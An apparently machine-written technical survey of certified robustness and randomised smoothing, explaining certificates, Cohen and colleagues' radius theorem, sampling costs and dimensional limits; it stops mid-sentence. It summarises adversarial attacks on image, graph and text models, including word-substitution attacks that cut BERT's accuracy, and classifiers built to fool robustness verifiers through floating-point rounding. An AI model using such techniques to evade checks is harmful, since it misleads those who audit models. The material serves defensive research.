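# Certified robustness of neural networks against large structured perturbations, and the limits of randomised smoothing

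## What a robustness certificate promises, and what makes a perturbation large or structured

Certified robustness is the study of proofs about how a neural network behaves when someone tampers with its input. Most of the work concerns classifiers, which compute a score for each possible label of an input, such as a photograph, and predict the label with the highest score. Small deliberate changes to the input can flip that prediction, and researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. Many early defences worked against the attacks known at the time but later failed against stronger ones, and researchers developed certificates to end that cycle. A certificate is a proof that the prediction stays the same for every input in a stated set, so no attack limited to that set can change it.

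Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most frequent answer. It provides robustness certificates for large networks, but these cover only small sets of changes. A real attacker may put a sticker on a road sign, rotate a photograph, add a batch of false links to a social network or append a paragraph to a prompt, and the certificates usually don't cover such changes. How far they can be extended to do so is still an open problem, with different partial answers for images, graphs and text.

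### An image, a graph and a sentence

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attacked GoogLeNet, an image classifier. For each pixel value in a photograph, they computed whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, then moved every value by 0.007 in that direction. That step matches the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record, so the picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet gave it a different label.

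An attacker can perturb a graph by changing its links as well as the data attached to each node. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) attacked a graph neural network on Cora-ML, a set of 2,810 scientific papers joined by 7,981 citation links. The model predicts each paper's topic from the words in its abstract and the papers it is linked to. The attack could add or remove links and words, with the total number of changes limited to the target paper's number of links plus two. The model classified 90% of the target papers correctly before the attack and 1% after it was retrained on the altered graph. Smaller changes can also work. In *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2018) found that deleting one well-chosen link succeeded about 10% of the time on small graphs.

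For text, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, ranked the words of a passage by how much the model's confidence dropped when they deleted each one, then replaced the most influential words with near-synonyms until the model's label changed. In one film review, changing "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully" was enough to flip a recurrent network's label. The attack reduced the language model BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% by replacing about one word in six.

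Each of these attacks has a threat model, a description of what the attacker may change, by how much, and usually what the attacker knows. Jin and colleagues' attacker could only query the model and read its confidence scores. Certificates normally assume a stronger attacker, who knows the network's architecture and every parameter. The perturbation set is all the altered inputs that a threat model allows. For the photograph, it contains every image whose values each differ from the original by at most 0.007. For a 20-word review in which up to three of the words can be replaced, each with one of 50 candidate synonyms, it contains about 140 million texts before any filtering for grammar or meaning.

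Researchers disagree about which altered texts a perturbation set should include. Jin and colleagues' human judges gave the altered film reviews an average similarity of 0.91, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, examined four word-substitution attacks on BERT and concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed changed the meaning. If they are right, some of BERT's "errors" were reasonable answers to different sentences, and a certificate that required the original label for those sentences would require a wrong answer.

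### Norms and balls

The standard way to measure the size of a change to an image is to subtract the original from the altered image, value by value, and take a norm of the differences. For example, if an attacker changes an input with four values by (3, 0, −4, 0), the size of the change is the norm of that vector.

| Norm | What it measures | Value for (3, 0, −4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | how many entries changed | 2 |
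| L2 | Euclidean length: the root of the summed squares | √(9 + 16) = 5 |
| L-infinity | the largest single change | 4 |

All inputs within distance r of the original form a ball of radius r. In two dimensions, the L2 ball is a disc and the L-infinity ball is a square. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) illustrates the scale of L2 distances. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L2 radius of 1.0 allows a change of the full 255 brightness levels in one pixel, 25 levels in 100 pixels, or 8 levels in 1,000 pixels.

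The same change can be very small in one norm and large in another. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and nobody would notice if every value moved by one brightness level. The L-infinity size of that change is 1/255, the smallest possible for a nonzero change at 8 bits. Its L2 size is about 1.5, which puts it outside the L2 ball of radius 1, a ball just large enough to let one value go from black to white.

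### What the certificate asserts

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, define a certificate as a yes-or-no function. For a classifier f, an input x and a radius r:

cert(x, r) = yes ⇒ f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance r of x.

A certification method is sound if the network's prediction is constant throughout the ball around every input it certifies. A sound method is also complete if, whenever it fails to certify an input, the ball contains another input with a different prediction. Most practical methods are sound but incomplete, so a failure to certify may mean that the network is vulnerable there or only that the method's bounds were too loose.

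*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) treats certification as finding, for each rival label, the smallest lead that the correct label has over it anywhere in the ball. If this minimum is positive for every rival, no attack inside the ball can succeed. A complete method computes the minimum exactly. An incomplete method computes a provable lower bound on it and certifies the input if that bound is positive for every rival. Complete verification is NP-complete for standard networks, and the worst-case running time of every known algorithm grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the network.

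The certified radius is the largest r for which the method can prove that the prediction stays the same within distance r of the input. It is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction. If that nearest input lies at distance 0.9 but the method can prove robustness only up to 0.5, the certified radius is 0.5. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, stress that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A network may resist every attack anyone can devise, with no way to prove that it is robust. For a linear classifier, an exact formula gives the distance from an input to the decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny.

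The definition of a certificate does not depend on the correct label, so a wrong answer can be certified. The usual summary figure is certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test inputs that the model both classifies correctly and certifies at r. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs with a thousand classes, Cohen and colleagues' best classifier at L2 radius 1.0 had an ordinary accuracy of 57% and a certified accuracy of 37%, so 20% of the test images were classified correctly but not certified at that radius.

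Certificates also differ in how certain they are. A deterministic certificate is mathematically guaranteed to hold, while a probabilistic one can be wrong with a small probability that the user sets in advance. Smoothing is probabilistic because nobody can compute exactly how often a network returns a label under noise, so it has to be estimated from samples. For each image, Cohen and colleagues drew 100,000 noisy copies and accepted at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius.

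A weaker kind of guarantee is easy to confuse with this one. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the computationally demanding certificate with a faster stand-in and control how often it errs on average over future inputs, a guarantee they call marginal, as opposed to pointwise. With the tolerance at 5% and a small L2 radius of 0.14, their stand-in approved 56% of ImageNet inputs using one network evaluation for the certification step, while ordinary smoothing certified 70% using 1,950. However, an approval no longer guarantees a small error probability for the particular input, and the errors could all fall on one class or one group of users.

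Even a deterministic proof may not hold for the deployed network, because it assumes real-number arithmetic, or at least arithmetic that the verifier has modelled, and deployed networks round. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) presents networks that detect the order and precision of floating-point operations and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier tested was vulnerable to this construction. These networks were designed to exploit the verifiers, so the result does not show that ordinary networks routinely violate their certificates. It does show that a theoretically sound proof does not guarantee the behaviour of the deployed program.

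### Random noise is the defender's tool

The guarantee from randomised smoothing covers every perturbation shorter than the certified radius, not just random ones. The defender adds the noise after the attacker has chosen a perturbation, and the guarantee holds even if the attacker optimised that perturbation with full knowledge of everything except the particular random draws. The noise is also much larger than the perturbations it protects against. At the setting behind the 37% figure, a typical noise vector on a 224-by-224 colour image has an L2 length of about 194, while the certified radius is 1.0.

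The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, which takes the vote. The original network's good behaviour under random noise does not by itself prove anything about chosen perturbations. For example, the network might be wrong only in a tiny region next to the input, which random noise would almost never hit but an attacker could target.

Real networks are less extreme than that, but the gap is still wide. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, calculate this gap for a linear classifier, where the errors fill everything on the far side of a flat boundary. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ causes errors at a rate μ, the nearest error lies at distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, the distance is 0.23. In the 3,072 dimensions of a small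 colour image, a typical sample of that noise has length 5.54. So a classifier that is correct under 99% of these random changes fails under a chosen change less than a twentieth as long. When Ford and colleagues measured neural networks trained on two image datasets, most test points lay close to this linear prediction.

High-dimensional geometry explains the gap between random and worst-case perturbations. Only the part of a perturbation that points towards the decision boundary helps to change the classification, and in a high-dimensional space a random direction has very little of it. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that when the boundary is nearly flat, a perturbation in a random direction must be roughly √d times as long as the worst-case one to cross it, where d is the number of dimensions. They also considered an attacker who can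 choose the best direction within a random subspace. If that subspace has 1% of the dimensions, the factor falls to about 10.

In the three examples above, random changes did much less damage than chosen ones wherever the researchers tested both. False links to randomly drawn papers on other topics left 61% of the Cora targets correctly classified, compared with 1% for the chosen changes, though the chosen changes could also alter words. BERT's accuracy was 68.3% when Jin and colleagues replaced randomly picked words and 11.5% when they replaced targeted ones. Training on random noise made little difference to adversarial errors. Goodfellow and colleagues' network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples after ordinary training, 86.2% or 90.4% after training with noise, depending on the kind, and 17.9% after training on adversarial examples.

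If a network returns one label on at least 99% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, the theorem of Cohen and colleagues gives a certified radius of 0.23, the same number as before. The measurement is also the same, but the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier rather than to the network itself.

### Large and structured are two difficulties

For certification, a perturbation is large when it lies outside the certified set. A change of L2 size 0.8 is therefore small for a classifier certified at radius 1.0 and large for one certified at 0.5, regardless of how it looks to a person. One possible remedy is to enlarge the certified ball with a better proof or a better network.

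A perturbation is structured when it follows a pattern that a bound on total size describes poorly. Certifying a larger ball may not help with such perturbations. For example, a one-line image of four pixels might have a single bright spot, (0, 9, 0, 0). Sliding the spot one place to the right changes the image by (0, −9, 9, 0), which has L2 size 12.7. Erasing the spot changes it by (0, −9, 0, 0), which has size 9. Any L2 ball around the original image that contains the harmless shift therefore also contains the blank image, and a classifier that is constant on that ball cannot distinguish an image with the spot from a blank one. The certificate should instead cover a set containing only the shifts. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue more generally that norm-based threat models are unlikely to cover rotations and translations.

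A perturbation can be large or structured without being both. Changing ten neighbouring pixels by 80 levels each produces a tiny patch, which is structured but still fits inside an L2 ball of radius 1.0. Patternless noise of length 3 lies outside that ball.

Perturbations of graphs and text are normally structured. Counting altered links is a natural L0 measure for graphs, but Zügner and colleagues thought a limit on the number of altered links was too crude on its own, and also required the altered graph to keep a realistic distribution of links per node. Text can change length, and then there is no entry-by-entry difference to measure. Zargarbashi and colleagues explain that insertions also make the direction of the change matter. The defender receives the altered input and wants to know whether the original would have had the same label. Direction makes no difference with a norm ball,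 because if one input is within r of another, the reverse is also true. But if the attacker inserts words, the original is what remains after deleting them, so the defender needs a certificate against deletions.

### What theorems, attacks and benchmarks can show

For a given input, classifier and way of measuring change, the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction is a definite number, but nobody can usually compute it for large networks. A theorem that certifies radius 0.5 shows that this distance is at least 0.5, and an attack that succeeds with a change of size 0.9 shows that it is at most 0.9. Li and colleagues describe verification as approaching the distance from below and attack as approaching it from above. The two meet only if the verifier is complete or the attack never misses an adversarial example that exists.

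A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, because a stronger search might succeed. A proof rules out every successful attack within a given perturbation set, but it applies only to that set. For example, a proof for an L2 ball does not bound the effect of a rotation that takes the input outside the ball.

Benchmarks average these facts about single inputs over a test set. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of inputs that are classified correctly and robustly, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the same share, provided both use the same classifier, test inputs and perturbation set. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images, so the sampling error on their 37% is roughly four percentage points either way. The averages also depend on how the inputs were chosen. The Cora figures come from 40 target papers in each of five runs, which Zügner and colleagues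 picked from papers that their stand-in model had classified correctly. They took the ten classified with the most confidence, the ten with the least, and twenty at random.

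## Theorems for smoothing: how averaging over noise yields a guarantee

Most certification methods analyse a network's weights layer by layer. Randomised smoothing calculates a certified radius from the network's votes on noisy copies of the input alone. This is possible because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs largely overlap, so the votes at one input limit what the votes at the other can be. Three papers from 2018 and 2019 used this overlap to prove a certified radius, each obtaining a larger radius than the last from the same votes.

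### From privacy to robustness

The first argument came from differential privacy, a framework for publishing statistics about a database without revealing anybody's record. A randomised algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two databases d and d′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

P(A(d) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(d′) ∈ S) + δ.

When ε and δ are small, it is hard to tell from the output which of the two databases produced it. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. They added noise to the image, or to the output of an early layer, so that the network's scores for each label were private with respect to image changes up to a chosen size. Any calculation on a private output is also private, so the layers after the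 noise can have any form. The method was therefore the first certified defence to scale to ImageNet, where they applied it to Google's Inception network.

The certificate takes two short steps. Let s_A be the leading label's score, averaged over the noise, and s_B a rival's. A permitted change to the image can push the leader down to (s_A − δ)/e^ε at the lowest, and lift the rival to e^ε·s_B + δ at the highest. The prediction therefore cannot change if

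s_A > e^(2ε)·s_B + (1 + e^ε)·δ.

With ε = 0.5 and a negligible δ, the leader needs about 2.7 times the rival's score.

This condition is stricter than necessary, because differential privacy limits the probability of every set of outputs, while a certificate only requires the leading label to stay the same. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, instead used Rényi divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. They calculated the smallest divergence that could change the leading label, given the two largest vote shares. Shifting the centre of the Gaussian noise by a short distance produces only a small divergence, and passing the noisy images through a network cannot increase it. If the divergence stays below the calculated minimum, the leading label does not change.

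For example, suppose σ = 0.5, and the network returns one label on 90% of noisy copies and a rival on the other 10%. The condition of Lecuyer and colleagues, combined with the standard formula for Gaussian noise in differential privacy, certifies a radius of about 0.20. The formula of Li and colleagues gives about 0.52. Cohen and colleagues proved a radius of 0.64, and that nobody can certify a larger one from those two vote shares.

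### The worst network consistent with the votes

Suppose the base classifier f returns label A on at least a share p_A of the noisy copies of x, and an attacker then moves the input to x′, a distance r away. The proof assumes nothing else about f, so it considers every classifier that returns A on at least that share at x and finds the one that returns A least often on noisy copies of x′. If even that classifier returns A on more than half of the noisy copies of x′, then f does too.

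1. The noisy copies of x form a cloud around x, and the noisy copies of x′ form a cloud of the same shape around x′. The base classifier returns A on some region of the input space. That region must hold at least p_A of the first cloud, and in the worst case it holds as little as possible of the second.
2. At each point, divide the density of the second cloud by the density of the first. Points with a low ratio supply the required votes at x while giving A very few votes at x′. The worst region therefore takes in points in order of rising ratio until it holds exactly p_A of the first cloud. Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that the same ranking gives the best possible test for deciding which of two distributions produced a sample.
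3. For two Gaussian clouds with the same σ, the ratio depends only on how far a point lies along the line from x to x′. All points below a given ratio therefore form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to that line.
4. A half-space that holds p_A of the cloud around x has its boundary at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. The attacker has moved r closer to it, so A's share at x′ is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹ and converts a number of standard deviations back into a probability. This share is above one half as long as r < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

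With more than two labels, the same reasoning applies to each rival. If the strongest rival, B, has at most a share p_B at x, the worst case places B's region in a half-space on the far side, and B's share at x′ can rise to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). Label A stays ahead as long as r is less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

For an ImageNet photograph with σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.90 and p_B = 0.10, the two Φ⁻¹ terms are 1.28 and −1.28, and R is 0.64. An attack of length 0.5 could cut A's share from 90% to 61% at worst, which still leaves A in the majority. If the defender could show that no rival had more than 2% of the votes, R would rise to 0.83. Cohen and colleagues found that the remaining votes usually go to one runner-up, so they set p_B = 1 − p_A, which shortens the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

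The formula does not include the number of pixels, because only movement along one line matters. The dimension still restricts the radius in other ways. The theorem holds for any f, so the network can have any size and design.

Later work restated the result in terms of a Lipschitz constant, the most a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Φ⁻¹(vote share) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, however abruptly the base classifier's output changes. In the example, Φ⁻¹(vote share) starts at 1.28 and can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance. It therefore stays above zero, and A keeps its majority, at any distance less than 0.64.

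### What "tight" means

Cohen and colleagues call their bound tight because, for any perturbation longer than R, the half-space from the proof is a base classifier with exactly the same vote shares at x whose smoothed prediction changes. Certifying a larger radius at the same σ therefore requires information about the network beyond those shares. The same argument shows that the set certified using Gaussian noise and only the vote shares is exactly an L2 ball.

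Even though the bound is tight, a particular smoothed classifier can be robust well beyond the certified radius R. If the base classifier is linear with two labels, R is exactly the distance to the decision boundary, but for other classifiers the true distance can be much larger. For example, suppose that inputs lie on a line, σ = 1, and the base classifier returns B within 0.61 of x and A everywhere else. Noisy copies of x fall in B's interval 46% of the time, so the base classifier returns A for the other 54% and the certified radius is 0.1. Noisy copies of any other point fall in that interval less often, so the smoothed classifier returns A everywhere and no perturbation can change its prediction.

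### From the theorem to an algorithm

Cohen and colleagues estimate the vote shares from samples, in four steps:

1. Draw 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent label as a guess at the winner.
2. Draw 100,000 fresh copies and count the votes for that label.
3. Convert the count into a lower bound on p_A with the Clopper-Pearson method, which finds the smallest true share that would still produce a count this high with probability 0.1%.
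4. If the bound is one half or less, abstain. Otherwise return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The second step needs fresh copies because a label may have won the first count by chance, and reusing those votes would overstate its share. A wrong guess in the first step normally leads only to an abstention.

If a label wins 90,300 of the 100,000 votes for an ImageNet photograph at σ = 0.5, the lower bound on its probability under noise is 0.900 and the certified radius is 0.64, about 1/300 of the noise's typical length of 194. With the same share of only 1,000 votes, the bound would be about 0.87 and the radius about 0.56.

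Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified. The formula goes to infinity as p_A approaches 1, but a finite number of votes cannot show that p_A equals 1. If all n votes agree and the permitted error is 0.001, the lower bound on p_A is 0.001^(1/n), which approaches 1 slowly as n grows.

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on p_A | Largest radius, in units of σ | Largest radius at σ = 0.5 |
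|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99312 | 2.46 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35 | 2.17 |

Ten times as many network evaluations, from 100,000 to a million, add only 0.26 to the largest radius at σ = 0.5.

Predicting a label without certifying a radius took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet photograph with 100 noisy copies, compared with 110 seconds for a certificate. Prediction also abstains when the two leading labels are too close to separate, which happened on 12% of test images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this, because a perturbation just inside the certified radius may leave the correct label barely ahead, and the classifier will then often abstain. The attacker can therefore disrupt a system that needs an answer every time, even though the certificate rules out a wrong label.

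### Better base classifiers

Cohen and colleagues trained a separate network for each noise level on ImageNet, with these certified accuracies.

| σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

The sudden zeros come from the sampling ceiling, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.91 for σ = 0.5. More noise raises the ceiling, but the network recognises fewer of the noisy images, so accuracy falls at every radius that less noise could also certify. In 2019, the only other certified results on full-size ImageNet came from earlier versions of smoothing. Later gains relied on the same theorem and came mostly from base classifiers that are more accurate on noisy images.

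The theorem holds for any network, but it certifies very few images when the network was not trained on noisy ones. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary smoothing with and without such training at σ = 0.5. On ImageNet, ordinary smoothing classified 56.5% of images correctly with a positive certified radius when the network had been trained on noisy images, and 0.4% when it had not. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the figures were 63.4% and 8.4%.

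Salman, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, searched during training for perturbations that fool the smoothed classifier and taught the network to label the perturbed inputs correctly. The proof doesn't depend on the attack, so the guarantee holds even if the search misses the worst perturbation. Better training helps by increasing the network's vote shares. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, certified one of the released CIFAR-10 networks at σ = 0.5. Its certified accuracy at radius 1.0 was 33.8%, compared with 22% for the network of Cohen and colleagues. Adversarial training may not explain the whole difference, since some of the released networks had also been pretrained on ImageNet.

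Another approach leaves the classifier unchanged and removes noise from its input. In *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), Salman and colleagues trained a denoising network and placed it in front of a pretrained classifier. The pair counts as a single base classifier, so the theorem's guarantee still applies. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues replaced the custom denoiser with an existing diffusion model. Diffusion models generate images by starting from Gaussian noise and removing it in stages, so they can already do the denoising this method requires. Without any retraining, the method certified 71% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, which was 30 percentage points above denoised smoothing with a custom denoiser and 14 above the previous best by any method. The highest figure at that radius in Lin and colleagues' 2026 ImageNet comparison is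 58.9%, though all entries there use σ = 0.5.

Results with diffusion denoisers depend heavily on the setting. Zargarbashi and colleagues certified 51.6% of images at radius 0.5 and 48.2% at radius 0.75, using σ = 0.5, 10,000 noisy copies, a diffusion denoiser and a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches). *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that extra denoising steps add randomness of their own and lower accuracy on unattacked images.

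Denoised images also differ somewhat from the clean photographs the classifier learned from, which *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) tries to correct. Its comparison on handwritten digits suggests that training a classifier for noise can still work better than denoising on simple data. At σ = 0.25 and radius 0.75, plain smoothing certified 69.0%, adversarial training 79.6%, a pretrained diffusion denoiser 90.2%, and SmoothMix, a training method designed for smoothing, 96.9%. A diffusion model can also classify images itself. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) reports better results than earlier methods on ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, using only 1,000 noisy copies per image.

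### Cutting the cost of sampling

At 110 seconds per image, certifying the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set would take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor. A diffusion model adds more time, because every noisy copy must also pass through it.

Some of this computation can be avoided without weakening the guarantee. Voráček published a method in 2024 that checks the votes as they come in and stops once there are enough to decide whether to certify the input, using confidence bounds that remain valid whenever the sampling stops. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, it took 25 seconds per ImageNet image instead of 124 and certified 45.6% of images at radius 0.5, against 45.4% for ordinary smoothing. Each input still gets its own guarantee. The larger savings announced in 2026 come from predicting how the votes would fall instead of classifying noisy copies, which changes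 what the certificate means.

In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) train a second network, the surrogate, to predict from a clean image the vote shares that sampling would have produced. They compare its predictions with real votes on a separate set of images and find a margin large enough to cover most of its overestimates. For a new image, they subtract the margin from the predicted share and use the result in the usual formula. This takes one network evaluation instead of 10,000. On four image collections, the largest being Tiny ImageNet, the share of images classified correctly with a positive radius stayed within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary sampling. Preparing the surrogate takes a lot of computation, so the method only saves computation overall after roughly 50,000 to 100,000 images.

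In *RRISE*, the margin is guaranteed only on average, for a chosen proportion of images from the same source. In the main experiments, Park and colleagues allow a total error of 25% for both their own method and the sampling baseline, whereas Cohen and colleagues allowed 0.1% per image. The proof also covers only the smoothed classifier around a clean image, but the deployed system returns the surrogate's predictions, and the surrogate is an ordinary network. An attacker can look for a perturbation that fools the surrogate, and a margin measured on clean images does not cover inputs chosen this way.

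The proxy certificates of Zargarbashi and colleagues also hold only on average, but they allow for attacked inputs. The simplest one approves an image if the network's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold set using 200 to 500 unlabelled images. To make the error rate hold under attack, they apply the smoothing formula to the error rate itself. If at most 5% of attacked images may be wrongly approved at radius 0.14 with σ = 0.5, the threshold must keep the rate on unattacked images below about 2.7%. This limit falls to 0.4% at radius 0.5 and 0.08% at radius 0.75. A few hundred images are too few to establish a rate as low as 0.08%, so the basic method certifies nothing at radius 0.75.

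This correction explains why the proxies do well only at small radii. For a standard ImageNet network, certified accuracy fell from 56.1% to 48.5% at radius 0.14, but from 47.6% to 28.0% at radius 0.5. The number of network evaluations per image fell from 2,000 to 51, of which 50 are for the vote over noisy copies that chooses the label. Zargarbashi and colleagues also describe a version that runs the full sampling whenever the proxy does not certify an image. It certifies slightly more images than ordinary smoothing, but it needs 829 evaluations on average and its guarantee still holds only on average.

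Lin and colleagues claim that their method, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, keeps a guarantee for each input. They approximate the network near the image by a linear function, calculate how Gaussian noise would spread through it to the label scores, and fit a simple probability distribution to the result. They then draw 100,000 samples from that distribution, which takes little compute, and apply the Clopper-Pearson bound as usual. Certification took 10.8 seconds per ImageNet image instead of 123.5, and on a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, the time for one CIFAR-10 network fell from 691 seconds to 1.4.

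The claim is not well supported, because the confidence bound covers the error from drawing a finite number of samples from the fitted distribution but not the error in the fit. Lin and colleagues bound one part of the fitting error, but their bound contains an unspecified constant and is not used to compute the radius. Their own results suggest that the error is large. On CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, their method certified 85.4% of images at some positive radius, while ordinary sampling certified 8.4%. With 100,000 noisy copies, ordinary sampling measures the vote shares to within about half a percentage point. For most of the images their method certified, the correct label therefore does not win a clear majority, and the fitted distribution must be overstating its share. The resulting radius is an estimate with no proven guarantee, either for each input or on average.

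### When rounding breaks the proof

All of these theorems assume exact arithmetic, but computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, and round after each operation. Rounding can invalidate other kinds of certificate too, including those for linear classifiers. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) repairs these by calculating with intervals guaranteed to contain the exact value. In smoothing, rounding causes a more basic problem than a slightly wrong radius.

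The proof relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of neighbouring inputs. Voráček and Hein showed that rounding can almost destroy that overlap. When a computer adds noise to a number a, rounding limits the possible results, and a different number gives a partly different set. One can detect the difference by subtracting a from the noisy value, adding it back, and checking whether the value is unchanged. They used this test as a base classifier on single numbers, with a = 210/255 and σ = 0.5. Every noisy copy of a passed, and the standard algorithm certified a radius of 1.9. At 0, which is 0.82 away and therefore inside that radius, 46% of the noisy copies passed and the prediction was different.

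An image provides thousands of such clues. Voráček and Hein constructed a classifier with a certified accuracy of 100% at radius 3 on a thousand CIFAR-10 images, even though each image has an adversarial example within distance 1. A standard network architecture can carry out the test, so a dishonest company could hide it inside a normal classifier and pass an official robustness check on a known set of images. Voráček and Hein found no sign that ordinary networks behave this way.

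Their repair rounds every noisy pixel to a whole brightness level before the network receives it. The rounding counts as part of the base classifier, so the theorem still applies. It also leaves each pixel with a finite number of possible noisy values. A program can calculate their probabilities to any precision and sample them using random whole numbers, so no uncontrolled rounding error reaches the network. When the program reused one set of noise for all images, certification took 8.67 seconds per ImageNet image instead of 8.65, and certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. With the repair, the classifier on single numbers gets a certified radius of 0.6, less than the 0.82 at which its prediction changes.

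## Theorems against smoothing: why the guaranteed radius stays small

Researchers who attack image classifiers often let every pixel value change by up to 8 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values, and changing all of them by 8 gives a perturbation of L2 length 8/255 × √150,528, or about 12.2. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies, the smoothing method of Cohen and colleagues cannot certify an L2 radius above 1.9.

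In d dimensions, the L-infinity ball of radius ε is a cube whose corners lie at an L2 distance of ε√d from its centre. The largest such cube that fits inside an L2 ball of radius r therefore has ε = r/√d, so an L2 certificate of radius r covers any change of up to r/√d in every value.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Values per image, d | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| √d | 55 | 388 |
| L2 length of a change of 8/255 in every value | 1.74 | 12.2 |
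| Change per value covered by an L2 radius of 1.9 | 8.7/255 | 1.25/255 |

On CIFAR-10, an L2 radius of 1.9 would cover the whole attack, but few images have a certified radius that large. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the standard certificate certified at most 17% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 1.75.

### More noise hides the picture

The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A), so one way to enlarge it is to raise σ. If a network returned the right label on 90% of noisy copies, a radius of 12.2 would require σ = 9.5. Even if all 100,000 votes agreed, the radius could be at most 3.8σ, so σ would have to be at least 3.2. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so even this smaller σ would make the typical noise in each value more than three times the difference between black and white, and the network would still have to recognise the object.

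In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020), Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at several noise levels and averaged their certified radii in two ways.

| σ | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean radius, correctly classified images | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 1.40 | 1.80 |
| Mean radius, all images (errors count as zero) | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.32 |

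As σ increases, the network recognises fewer images, but the radii of those it still recognises grow. The ratio of the two rows implies that accuracy fell from about 82% at σ = 0.12 to 18% at σ = 3.00, compared with 10% for guessing. The average radius over all images peaks at around σ = 0.5 and then declines.

### Three limits from 2020

Cohen and colleagues left open whether a distribution other than the Gaussian would suit the L-infinity norm better. In 2020, three groups concluded that none can do much better as images grow. Their results cover all Lp norms, which are calculated by raising the size of each change to the power p, adding the results and taking the p-th root. The largest change counts for more as p increases, and L-infinity is the limiting case.

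Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, worked out how much noise a guarantee needs. They considered any noise distribution that protects every possible base classifier within an Lp radius ε, provided the leading label is ahead of the runner-up by more than a share δ of the votes. For p above 2, at least 99% of the pixel values must receive noise with a variance of at least a constant times

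d^(1−2/p) · ε² · (1−δ)/δ².

The proof has four steps:

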